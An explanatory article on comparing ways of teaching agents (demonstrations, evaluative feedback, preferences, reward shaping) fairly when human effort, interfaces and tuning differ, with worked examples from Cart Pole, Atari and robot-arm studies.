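# How to compare methods of teaching agents fairly when human effort, interfaces and tuning differ

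## What is being compared when two ways of teaching an agent are compared?

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. Agents play video games, steer simulated cars and move robot arms. Many learn by trial and error alone, but people can also teach them. A person can perform the task while software records it, tell the agent what to do in certain situations, judge what it does, pick the better of two examples of its behaviour, or add rewards that guide its practice. Researchers have worked on all of these methods for decades and often compare them to find out which works best.

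A study that compares ways of teaching an agent gives each one a score. That score mostly reflects the whole arrangement of people, devices, instructions, settings and luck that produced it, not just the way of teaching. Understanding why takes some knowledge of how each kind of teaching works.

### The task and its vocabulary

The examples here use Cart Pole, a small task in which a cart slides along a track with a pole hinged on top and the agent tries to keep the pole upright. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page describes the standard software version. At each step, the agent observes a state made up of four numbers: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle and the speed at which that angle changes. It then takes one of two actions, pushing the cart left or right. Each step gives the agent a reward of +1, where a reward is a number that scores a single step. An attempt,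 called an episode, ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. "Push towards the side on which the pole leans" is a policy, if a crude one. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

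The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent that balances the pole for all 500 steps has a return of 500 without discounting and about 99.3 with γ = 0.99. The reward function built into a test task is called its ground-truth reward. Researchers normally use it to score the trained agent, whatever the agent learned from.

Without a teacher, the agent learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting its policy to raise the return. Many algorithms keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step, the algorithm moves this estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring. In Cart Pole, learning is slow at first because the agent gets the same +1 reward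 whether the pole is upright or about to fall, so only an episode ending early shows that it did badly.

### How an agent learns from a teacher

A demonstration is a recording of the teacher doing the task. As the teacher steers the cart, software stores each state with the action the teacher took in it. The simplest algorithm, behavioural cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a function that predicts the teacher's action from the state. Its main weakness, according to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021), is that errors compound. A good demonstrator rarely lets the pole tip far, so the recording holds few badly tilted states. A small mistake takes the agent to a state unlike any in its data, where it makes a larger mistake. The DAgger algorithm reduces this problem by letting the agent drive and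 then collecting the teacher's actions for the states the agent reached. It needs the same kind of information from the teacher, but collects it on a different schedule. Demonstration also requires a teacher who can do the task, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that agents trained this way struggle to outperform their demonstrator.

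Advice states which action to take, or which rule to follow, in a given situation, such as "if the pole leans right, push right". Some algorithms let advice change the policy directly, while others use it only to steer exploration (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020, *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*). When advice only steers exploration, the agent keeps learning from reward, so experience can still correct a bad rule.

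Evaluative feedback is a judgement, such as good, bad or a rating, of something the agent did. Knox and Stone (2009) introduced the best-known algorithm for it, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The teacher watches the agent and presses one key for good and another for bad. The algorithm uses these presses to fit a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how the teacher would judge action a in state s. The agent then takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up future judgements as a reinforcement learner adds up future rewards, since an attentive teacher has already considered where the action leads. When no key press arrives, the algorithm leaves Ĥ unchanged, because the teacher may have looked away. In fast tasks, the algorithm also needs to spread the credit for each key press over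 several recent steps. In a driving task with a step about every 150 milliseconds, Knox and Stone spread it over what the agent had done between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, or about three steps.

As Kaufmann and colleagues explain, a later algorithm, COACH, instead treats the same key presses as a measure of how much better an action was than the agent's current policy. Once the agent improves, a teacher who keeps pressing "good" for a merely adequate push gives TAMER consistent data but gives COACH misleading data. If the teacher's standards rise with the agent's skill, as Knox and Stone thought likely, the effect is roughly reversed. For comparisons, then, a teaching method is a kind of feedback together with the algorithm that learns from it, because "evaluative feedback" alone is not specific enough to test.

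A preference is a teacher's choice of the better of two short pieces of behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and fitted a reward function to their choices. Meanwhile the agent practised by ordinary reinforcement learning against the fitted reward. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the sums of the fitted rewards over clips A and B, then

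P(teacher prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

Suppose the current reward function gives clip A, in which the pole barely moves, a total of 3, and clip B, in which it wobbles, a total of 1. The model predicts that the teacher will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Fitting adjusts the reward function to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty is −ln 0.88, about 0.13, if the teacher picks A and about 2.13 if the teacher picks B, so choosing B changes the reward function much more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the prediction in this example to 0.84.

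The formula uses only the difference between the two totals. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step therefore changes no prediction for clips of equal length, but it may greatly change the agent's behaviour. If the constant makes every step's reward negative, an agent in Cart Pole does best by dropping the pole at once to end the episode. The teacher's choices cannot determine the constant, so the designer has to control its effect through how the algorithm scales the fitted rewards or how the task ends.

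Reward shaping adds extra reward to the task's own. It is easy to do badly. *Reinforcement Learning (2024)*, an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer agent that earns a bonus for contact with the ball and learns to touch it, step back and touch it again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. The designer first gives every state a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising the state looks. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

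F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the potential is 1 when the agent is touching the ball and 0 otherwise. Touching the ball then gives a shaping reward of γ, and stepping away gives −1 one step later, which is discounted to −γ. The total reward for the loop is γ − γ = 0.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general proof, which applies the same cancellation over more steps. Over two steps the extra rewards add up to γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)), and the terms in s₁ cancel. Over T steps everything cancels except γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If final states have a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the episode began. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. In tasks that never end, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows, as long as γ is below 1 and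 the potential is bounded. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further knowledge of the task, a bonus of any other form can change the best policy.

The theorem covers which policy is best, not how fast an agent finds it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested shaping on Cart Pole with a potential that was highest when the pole stood straight. They then shifted the potential of all non-final states by a constant, which doesn't change how those states rank. When the shift lowered the reward for an ordinary step or left it unchanged, agents learned faster than unshaped agents and reached a better policy. When the shift raised that reward, their scores stayed close to zero. The likely reason is that such a shift also adds a large reward for letting the pole fall. With γ = 0.99, adding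 1 to every ordinary step means lowering the potential by 100, which adds about 100 to the reward for the step on which the pole falls. The discounted total of these additions is the same however long the episode lasts, but a new agent receives the reward for falling long before it has learned the value of a long episode.

Reward shaping also shows that a teaching method can be hard to distinguish from a technical setting. Wiewiora (2003) proved that a learner that keeps its Q estimates in a table makes the same updates with potential-based shaping as it would without shaping if the potential Φ(s) were added to its starting estimates. The two learners also behave alike, provided they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state. A study could therefore describe the same agent as taught by reward shaping or as given better starting values.

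### Scores belong to conditions

Nobody can run a method on its own. Someone has to give the feedback, through some device, for some length of time, to an algorithm with particular settings. The score that comes out is a function of all of it:

score = f(method, interface, teacher, feedback budget, hyperparameters, chance)

Studies compare conditions, and a condition is everything that one arm of a study fixes. The interface is the device, display and controls through which the teacher gives feedback. The teacher may be a person, who brings skill, practice and an understanding of the instructions, or a simulated teacher, a program that usually computes its feedback from the ground-truth reward. The feedback budget is the amount of feedback or human effort that the study allows. Hyperparameters are settings of the learning algorithm, such as its learning rate, chosen before training. Even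 when nothing else changes, two runs (complete trainings with different random seeds) give different scores because of chance differences in the starting positions of the cart, the initial numbers in a neural network and interruptions to the teacher.

Published studies tend to differ in many ways at once. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi tabulate selected studies by test task, interface, kind of feedback and algorithm. One study used critique read from facial expressions to teach a robot in a maze, with a deep Q-learning algorithm. Another used a game controller to give action advice to an actor-critic algorithm, in a grid world and on a wheeled robot. A third gave advice through a graphical interface to a Q-learner playing Pac-Man and Cart Pole. Comparing the results of any two of these studies would not show which factor caused a difference.

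Changing only one extra ingredient can be enough to spoil a comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory knew how many steps the pole would stay up under each of four conditions:

| | Gamepad | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 420 | 310 |
| Evaluative feedback | 360 | 350 |

A study that collects demonstrations with the gamepad and feedback with the keyboard finds 420 steps against 350, a lead of 70 for demonstrations. When both methods use the keyboard, feedback leads by 40, and when both use the gamepad, demonstrations lead by 60. Depending on the order of subtraction, the 70 steps split exactly into 60 for the method and 10 for the device, or into −40 for the method and 110 for the device. A difference in score can therefore be attributed to the method only when the other parts are equal or someone has measured their effect. A laboratory that had also tried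 feedback on the gamepad could subtract the 10 steps and report a lead of 60, but only for people using a gamepad. The table gives no general figure for the method because the method's effect depends on the device.

Some parts of the conditions cannot be made identical. Demonstrating requires controls that steer the cart, while judging requires two keys. TAMER has a window for assigning credit, and behavioural cloning has no equivalent. In such cases a researcher can only allocate resources to each condition by the same rule, for instance by giving each the same tuning budget, which is the number of hyperparameter settings tried before the reported result. Chance cannot be made equal either, so researchers average over many runs and, where people teach, over many people.

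Real data show the same dependence. Knox and Stone had nineteen people train TAMER agents on Mountain Car, a task in which a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. They compared these agents with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses no teacher. One version was tuned for the total reward after 3 episodes and the other for the total after 20. The average TAMER agent beat the first version throughout, but it beat the second only during the first five episodes, after which the two were about level. Agents from the five best trainers outperformed both versions, while agents from the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes. Some of that spread must be luck, because Knox and Stone picked out the best and worst trainers by their results. Even so, with the same method and task, whether TAMER came out ahead depended on who taught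 and how Sarsa(λ) was tuned.

### What to hold equal depends on the question

There is no single correct list of things to equalise, because people who ask which method is better may want to know different things.

Researchers who develop algorithms often want to know which one learns more from the same data. A clean test gives two algorithms the same recorded feedback and the same tuning budget. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this sort when they turned a set of demonstrations into a reward function and, as a baseline, also trained agents by behavioural cloning on the demonstrations. Their main experiment compared six kinds of feedback in ten test environments, using 10,000 items of each kind, all from simulated teachers. Descriptions, which attach a score to a group of similar states and actions, generally did best, though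 demonstrations did better on a swimming task. In this experiment, "the same data" means only the same number of items. A demonstration of up to 50 steps counts as one item, and so does a single number from 1 to 10. Equal counts may be a sensible convention for studying algorithms, but they are a poor measure of human effort, because people would need very different amounts of time to produce the two.

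Someone who has to pay teachers will ask instead which method gives the best agent per hour of a person's time. That comparison should hold the hours equal and let the amount of data differ. Christiano and colleagues report that people took three to five seconds over an average comparison, so an hour of uninterrupted answering yields between 720 and 1,200 preferences. The other method gets as many demonstrations or judgements as teachers from the same group can provide in an hour. The result also depends on what counts towards the hour. Knox and Stone told trainers in their Tetris experiment to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of teaching, so counting the practice would increase the expected time per agent by about two-thirds.

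A user with a robot and a job for it is choosing between complete systems. The comparison should let each system keep the interface and defaults its makers thought best, but the task, the teachers and the limits on their time should match the user's own. Chernova and Thomaz (2014), in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers*, point out that ordinary teachers have limited patience and give inconsistent input, so a trial with graduate students may favour the wrong system. Any difference in the results is between whole systems and can't be credited to demonstrations or preferences alone. The right measure also depends on what the user needs to limit, such as failed attempts or teaching time. Knox and Stone wanted agents for settings where every failed attempt is expensive, such as driving, so they compared agents after equal numbers of episodes, and TAMER did well early on. But the version of Sarsa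 tuned for 20 episodes reached about the same level on Mountain Car without a teacher, so it may be the better choice for someone who can run a simulator all night for free.

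## What does each piece of feedback cost the person who gives it?

To give two methods the same amount of human effort, a researcher needs a way to measure it. Counting pieces of feedback is the easiest way but usually the worst, because some pieces take much longer to give than others. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) taught agents to play nine video games using preferences and demonstrations (recorded play). At 15 recorded steps per second, the average demonstration lasted 78 seconds in Breakout and almost 17 minutes in Q\*bert. They assumed a person can give 750 preferences an hour, or one every 4.8 seconds. At that rate, one demonstration took as long as 16 preferences in Breakout and about 210 in Q\*bert. If a study of Q\*bert allowed 100 pieces of each kind of feedback, the preferences would take eight minutes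 and the demonstrations 28 hours.

Some pieces of feedback take no human time. In some of their experiments, Ibarz and colleagues paired clips of the agent's early play with clips from the demonstrations, and software marked the demonstration as better. This produced 1,000 labelled pairs without any human judgement.

### Minutes, sessions and money

Minutes of active work are a better unit, but researchers have to decide which minutes to count. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FOMI*, tested a handheld gripper for recording demonstrations of tasks such as washing a dish or moving fragile chips. People used it either to do the task by hand, with no robot present, or to control a robot remotely (teleoperation). Three operators worked in ten-minute sessions, and the researchers counted successful demonstrations, stopping the clock while anyone put objects back or recovered from a failure.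 That is reasonable for judging a gripper, but it leaves out more of the operators' time when they fail more often. In 90 minutes of moving chips by teleoperation with a virtual-reality controller, the operators had 2 successes and 92 failures, compared with 65 successes and 32 failures with the new gripper. The virtual-reality controller probably led to far more clearing up, which the recorded time excludes.

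Total session time includes waiting as well as the clearing up. In the Atari experiments where people gave the preferences, they labelled a batch of clips about every six hours while the agent practised between batches. At that pace, a full training run takes about 250 hours, and the teacher works for nine of them. Whether the other 241 hours are a burden on the teacher depends on what else they can do in that time.

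One way to measure the burden of giving feedback is to give teachers a second task. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), ten people supervised three robots while also doing a concentration task. The paper's algorithm keeps interventions within a set limit and requests help only when the robot's situation is unfamiliar or risky. Compared with the next best algorithm, it raised human performance by 58 per cent and robot performance by 80 per cent. Two algorithms could require the same number of minutes of help and still differ on this test if one interrupted people at worse moments.

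Measuring cost in money makes different people's hours comparable. In the Atari study, an expert game tester recorded the demonstrations, while contractors with no background in reinforcement learning gave the human preferences. Their hourly rates may well differ. The costs of computers and robots can be added to the same total. But prices vary from place to place, and a volunteer's hour counts as free even if the work is tiring.

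### How demanding the work is

None of these units measures how hard the work feels. Researchers usually measure that with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland introduced in 1988. Right after a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and temporal demand (how rushed they felt), as well as their effort, their frustration and how well they think they performed. Higher scores mean a heavier workload, so people who think they performed poorly give performance a high rating. In the original procedure, people also compare the six dimensions in pairs and choose which contributed more to the workload, and these choices determine how much weight each dimension gets. Many studies skip this step and take the plain average, known as Raw TLX.

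Scores from different studies may not be on the same scale. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) averages six ratings on a 21-point scale, while *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) uses five ratings from 1 to 7 and leaves out temporal demand. A score of 6 would mean light work in the first study and heavy work in the second.

The average can also hide which ratings changed. In *DexDirect* (2026), people who guided a robot arm by hand used less mental effort but more physical effort, which matters if the teachers are elderly or the session is long. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* points out that when two conditions have the same time limit, people may feel equally rushed in both. Including temporal demand in the average then dilutes any difference in the other ratings.

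A workload score can't replace a measure of time, because ten minutes of work and two hours of work can both score 12. Multiplying the score by the time doesn't solve the problem, since a rating of 12 isn't necessarily twice as much work as a rating of 6. The score also depends partly on the outcome. Teachers whose agent learns well will tend to rate their own performance higher and their frustration lower, so a method can look less demanding because it worked.

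Equal minutes may not be equally demanding either. *From Canada to Japan* (2025), a study of people controlling distant robots, reports that mental demand rose by about 15 per cent in the second session, although overall workload stayed level. The rise could be due to fatigue. It could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested six workload ratings, including mental demand, against three factors, and eighteen tests produce about one false positive on average at the usual significance threshold. It is safest to report both minutes and workload, with the six ratings shown separately.

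### Preferences and demonstrations on one axis

Ibarz and colleagues plotted performance against hours of human work, adding the time spent on demonstrations to the time spent on preferences. Their agents first imitated the demonstrations and then learned from preferences, much as those of Christiano and colleagues had. For comparison, some agents learned from preferences alone and others only imitated. Every agent that learned from preferences practised for 50 million steps, under one of four feedback budgets:

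| Schedule | Preferences | Hours at 750 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 6,800 | 9.1 |
| Half | 3,400 | 4.5 |
| Quarter | 1,700 | 2.3 |
| Sixth | 1,133 | 1.5 |

The demonstrations added between 12 minutes (Breakout and Private Eye) and 84 minutes (Q\*bert) of human time. Ibarz and colleagues report that using them typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, but the effect varied greatly from game to game.

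Demonstrations helped most in four games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from preferences alone, and in Hero, extra preferences did not help without demonstrations. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and the smallest set of preferences (2.9 hours of human time) beat agents with the full 6,800 preferences and no demonstrations (9.1 hours). With demonstrations, more preferences improved agents' scores in all four games.

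In Enduro, a driving game, someone spent 47 minutes recording demonstrations that made the agent worse. The demonstrator averaged 641 points. Agents without demonstrations reached about 1,400 points on the half schedule and 1,600 on the full one, but agents with demonstrations and automatic labels reached only about 1,200 on the full schedule. The demonstrations lowered scores partly because the algorithm kept pushing the agent towards the demonstrator's actions throughout training. When the researchers phased out this pressure, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

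Preferences sometimes hurt performance too. In Private Eye, agents that only imitated did better than agents that also learned from preferences, unless the automatic labels were included. In Beamrider, agents without demonstrations scored about 4,000 on the half schedule and 3,000 on the full one, but with demonstrations, scores rose as preferences were added. Agents mastered Pong with very few simulated preferences, but extra preferences helped considerably when they came from people. Breakout and Seaquest showed no clear trend. Breakout scores depended heavily on whether the agent happened to discover tunnelling behind the wall, which the demonstrator never used.

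The hours on this axis only partly reflect time that people actually spent. A simulated teacher gave most of the preferences, so the nine hours are an estimate that assumes a person would give 750 an hour in every game, without breaks. The demonstration time is the length of the recordings and excludes any practice the game tester needed to become an expert. The agents may also have needed less play than was recorded. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, already improved performance significantly, and half worked about as well as all of them. In Q\*bert, a single game would have taken about 17 minutes instead of 84.

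### Where the lead changes hands

A fuller account of the cost includes the time before the first item and between items:

cost = set-up and practice + (items × time per item) + waiting

Preferences that people give during trial runs, while a researcher is still choosing hyperparameters, belong in the same sum.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher needs 40 minutes to set up the controls and practise, then 2 minutes for each demonstration. To give preferences, the teacher needs 5 minutes of instructions, then 5 seconds per answer and 5 seconds of waiting for the next pair of clips. Suppose also that one demonstration improves the agent as much as 30 preferences.

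| Budget | Preferences | Demonstrations | Demonstrations, as equivalent preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 minutes | 330 | 10 | 300 |
| 90 minutes | 510 | 25 | 750 |

Preferences are ahead at 30 and 60 minutes, and demonstrations are ahead at 90. After the set-up, the teacher gives 6 preferences a minute or demonstrations worth 15 preferences a minute. For a budget of B minutes, the two methods are level when

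6(B − 5) = 15(B − 40),

which gives B ≈ 63 minutes.

The break-even point can change a lot depending on how the study counts the teacher's time. If it ignores waiting, preferences arrive at 12 a minute and the break-even point moves to 180 minutes. If it ignores set-up and practice, demonstrations perform better at every budget. If the same teacher sets up and practises once and then trains four agents, the break-even point falls to about 16 minutes per agent.

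The fixed exchange rate of 30 to 1 is the least realistic part of the example. In the Atari study, the benefit of extra demonstrations soon levelled off. If that happened here, preferences could outperform demonstrations again at a larger budget. A study that tests only one budget can't detect such a change, so it is better to measure performance at several.

### Results per hour

Some studies include time in the measure. Shen and colleagues reported successful demonstrations per ten minutes, and their figures show how much the choice of unit can matter. Agents that learned from 25 demonstrations per task succeeded in 70.5 per cent of 88 trials when the demonstrations were teleoperated, and in 42.0 per cent when they were made by hand. But the operators made 17.8 demonstrations in ten minutes by hand, against 8.4 by teleoperation. In the roughly 30 minutes it takes to make 25 demonstrations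 by teleoperation, they could make 53 by hand. Agents that learned from 50 demonstrations made by hand succeeded in 59.1 per cent of trials.

Teleoperation therefore leads by about 28 percentage points when the number of demonstrations is equal, but by only about 11 points when active time is equal. An 11-point lead is ten trials out of 88, which could easily be luck. With 100 demonstrations made by hand, which took about an hour, the success rate rose to 78.4 per cent. Shen and colleagues report no result for the 50 or so teleoperated demonstrations that an hour would yield, so the two methods can't be compared at that budget. Working by hand also requires no robot, which would be an advantage if the comparison were based on money.

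Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, divide results by human time. They studied fleets of robots that ask a smaller group of people for help and learn from the help they get. For N robots and M people, they define the return on human effort as the average over runs of

(M / N) × total reward of the fleet / (1 + total human time).

Human time increases by one at each step for every person steering a robot or resetting one that has fallen over or got stuck. Adding 1 to human time in the denominator prevents division by zero when nobody helps.

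In simulations of 100 robots and 10 supervisors, a new way of assigning people to robots achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the alternatives. One alternative learned only from demonstrations recorded in advance, so to keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave it extra demonstrations that took as much human time as the new method used. They adjusted another, which asked for help at random, to use the same amount of human time on average.

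However, the supervisors in the simulation were programs, and the calculation assumes that people can switch between robots instantly and always understand the situation they find. A real supervisor needs time to work out what has gone wrong. In a test with four real robot arms and two people, the new method did only slightly better.

Papers that report a ratio like this should also report its two parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one fleet completes 90 tasks with 10 units of help and another completes 300 tasks with 60 units. If the fleets are the same size, the first has the higher return on human effort, since 90/11 is about 8.2 and 300/61 is about 4.9. A warehouse manager with 300 orders to fill would still prefer the second fleet.

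### How much the agent learns from each item

A comparison of two kinds of feedback has to account for both the time each item takes and the information it gives the agent. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so 750 choices an hour give at most 750 bits. In practice they give less, because in games with rare rewards the two clips in many pairs are equally good.

Larian, Belsare and colleagues, in *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, studied how an agent can tell when it has had enough feedback. They measure how far its policy falls short of the best one:

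shortfall = (V\* − V) / (V\* − V_random)

Here V is the expected return of the agent's policy, V\* that of the best policy and V_random that of a random policy. A shortfall of 0 means the agent's policy is as good as the best one, and a shortfall of 1 means it is no better than acting at random. The agent doesn't know the true reward function, so it samples many reward functions that are plausible given the feedback so far and calculates its shortfall under each. The feedback is sufficient when the shortfall is below a chosen limit for a large enough share of the samples, such as 95 per cent.

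In a small simulated grid world, four demonstrations brought the bound on the shortfall close to zero, while 40 preferences left it clearly above zero. Corrections, in which the teacher improves on a path the agent took, worked better than preferences. Emergency stops, in which the teacher only halts the agent, produced no steady improvement.

The order changed when Larian and colleagues measured how far a full set of each kind of feedback narrows down the possible reward functions. Preferences then came first, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. This is because a full set of preferences ranks every possible path, whereas a few dozen cover only a small part of the ranking. A single perfect demonstration implies that the path shown is at least as good as every other path, which is equivalent to a great many separate comparisons.

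Larian and colleagues leave human effort to future work, but their result allows a rough calculation. Four demonstrations helped more than 40 preferences did, so demonstrations make better use of the teacher's time in this grid world if each takes less than ten times as long as a preference. Above that ratio, the experiment doesn't show which is better. The ratios in the Atari study ranged from 16 to 210, although those demonstrations were also much longer, with more than a thousand steps each. The grid-world result also depends on a teacher who knows the best path, and the Enduro agents show what can happen when the teacher doesn't.

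Researchers can also get more out of each item of feedback by asking better questions. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, reports that choosing the most informative pair of clips each time made preference learning about ten times as data-efficient as earlier methods. But the teacher may have to wait while the computer works out each question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher answers 100 chosen questions instead of 1,000 random ones, at 5 seconds each. The total time falls only if the computer needs less than 45 seconds per question. Preparing questions in batches reduces the wait.

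Feedback also takes longer to give when the teacher has to watch more clips. According to Bıyık, learning from comments in ordinary language was almost twice as fast in elapsed time as learning from comparisons between pairs of clips, because people watched one clip instead of two.

### The engineer's hours and the agent's practice

With reward shaping, the teacher is usually an engineer who writes the extra reward before training starts. A count of feedback items leaves out this work, which can take many attempts. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92 per cent of whom said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that trial and error was also used in all eight self-driving publications whose authors described how they had worked.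 Only one of the ten papers it examined closely described the reward function and related settings thoroughly, so readers had little chance of estimating how many hours the design took.

Spending hours on a reward function doesn't guarantee a good one either. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train an agent in a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. The experts chose the rewards, the learning algorithm and its settings. 53 per cent wrote a reward function whose best policy was not the one they wanted. For example, if the reward for not being thirsty is too large, the agent can earn the most by staying at the water and drinking. 68 per cent overfitted their reward function to their own algorithm or settings. If a study uses such a reward function to compare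 two algorithms, the one it was designed around has benefited from engineering time that the other did not receive.

Designer effort can be measured by time or by number of adjustments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) timed people as they designed reward functions for grid worlds. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) counted adjustments as eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Six of them saw a score for how well their current weights agreed with an expert's preferences between pairs of landings, and five did not. Those with the score made 44 adjustments on average, compared with 50 for those without it. Their agents landed on the pad in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 20 per cent, and their average workload rating on NASA-TLX was 2.81, compared with 4.07.

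Individual results varied widely around these averages. Of the five people without the score, four ended up with agents that never landed on the pad, and the fifth with agents that almost always did. One of those four had made 79 adjustments, while one person in the other group got a perfect result with 5. With groups this small, the benefit of the score is uncertain, and the number of adjustments is a poor guide to what they achieve.

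Even this study leaves out some of the time and effort involved. The expert had judged 148 pairs of clips beforehand, and the practitioners got instant feedback on their weights without training an agent. In ordinary trial and error, an engineer may need a training run to see the effect of each adjustment.

More practice by the agent can also replace some human time. Behavioural cloning needs no practice. The Atari agents that learned from preferences took 50 million steps each, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second, and even the full schedule of preferences covered less than 1 per cent of those steps. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the price of a step. At invented rates of $20 an hour for a teacher and $1 for a computer, the full schedule costs about $180 in human time and the 250-hour training run costs $250. At $15 an hour, a real robot taking the same number of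 steps at 15 per second would cost nearly $14,000. It would also use more human time, because someone would have to reset it whenever it got stuck.

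## How much of a measured difference comes from the interface?

The interface affects how many pieces of feedback a teacher can give in an hour and how much an agent learns from each one. The clearest evidence comes from robotics studies in which people always taught by demonstration but used different devices to do it. The device made almost no difference in some of these studies, but in one it changed the number of successful demonstrations seventeenfold.

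### Ways to steer a robot arm

In kinesthetic teaching, the teacher moves the robot's arm through the task by hand while the motors cancel the arm's weight. The alternative is teleoperation, in which the teacher controls the robot through a separate device. With a virtual-reality (VR) controller, the robot's gripper copies the movements of a handset. A spacemouse is a knob that the teacher pushes, tilts and twists to set the gripper's speed and direction. With a joystick or gamepad, the teacher uses sticks and buttons, often controlling one direction or rotation at a time. In gesture control, a sensor tracks the teacher's bare hand.

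Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, describe each device as a filter between what the teacher intends and what the recording contains:

recorded action = φ(intended action, physics of the robot)

Each device has its own φ. A joystick, for example, makes straight lines easy, so joystick recordings will contain more of them than the teacher would have drawn by hand. The agent learns only from the recordings, so it learns the device's effects along with the teacher's skill.

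### One teacher with three devices

Li and colleagues tested kinesthetic teaching, a VR controller and a spacemouse on three tasks: opening a drawer, turning a glass upside down, and pressing the top of a sanitizer bottle. One person, who had never used any of the devices before, gave all the demonstrations. This teacher practised equally with each device, then recorded 100 demonstrations per device and task, changing device after every ten. The researchers trained every agent with the same algorithm, diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into the next few movements. Each agent then made 20 attempts at its task, half of them in situations the demonstrations had not covered.

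Agents that learned from kinesthetic demonstrations did best on the glass and, by a large margin, on the drawer. On the sanitizer bottle, which requires firm pressure, they did worse than agents that learned from teleoperation.

Twenty attempts give only a rough estimate of how good an agent is. On the glass task, the kinesthetic agent succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts (70 per cent), and an agent that learned from a mixture of kinesthetic and VR demonstrations succeeded in 15 (75 per cent), a difference of one attempt. A result of 75 per cent is compatible with a true success rate from about 53 to 89 per cent. That range accounts only for chance in the test attempts, and a different teacher or another training run could shift the results further.

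### How a recording loses the force

The way demonstrations are recorded explains the sanitizer result. While a person moves the arm by hand, the robot's controller is not steering it, so there are no commands to record. The researchers record the gripper's positions instead. They then reset the task and have the robot move towards each recorded position in turn, and the commands from this replay become the training data. The replay also provides camera images without the teacher's hands in them.

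This works well when the arm moves through air. It works badly when the arm has to press on something, because the usual type of controller acts like a spring between the gripper and its target. Leaving out damping,

force = stiffness × (target position − current position).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher presses the gripper against a table with a force of 6 newtons. The recorded position is the surface of the table, as it would be for 1 newton or 20. During replay, the gripper reaches the surface, the gap between its target and actual positions closes, and the force drops to zero. With a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, the robot would press with 6 newtons only if its target were 2 centimetres below the surface.

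Li and colleagues had no force sensor. When the first replay failed, they ran a second one with a correction based on how far the gripper had fallen short. The robot then completed the task, but both its movements and the commands the agents learned from were jerky.

Kinesthetic teaching typically records only the motion, according to *Multimodal and Force-Matched Imitation Learning with a See-Through Visuotactile Sensor* (2023), but it doesn't have to. In *DexForce* (2025), Chen, Yu and colleagues put force sensors in a robot's fingers and moved each target position further into the object in proportion to the measured force. On six tasks, including unscrewing a nut and opening an earphone case, agents trained on the corrected targets succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts on average, while agents trained on the uncorrected positions almost never did. The poor sanitizer result therefore probably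 comes from how the experiment recorded force, and a laboratory with a force sensor might have found the opposite ranking.

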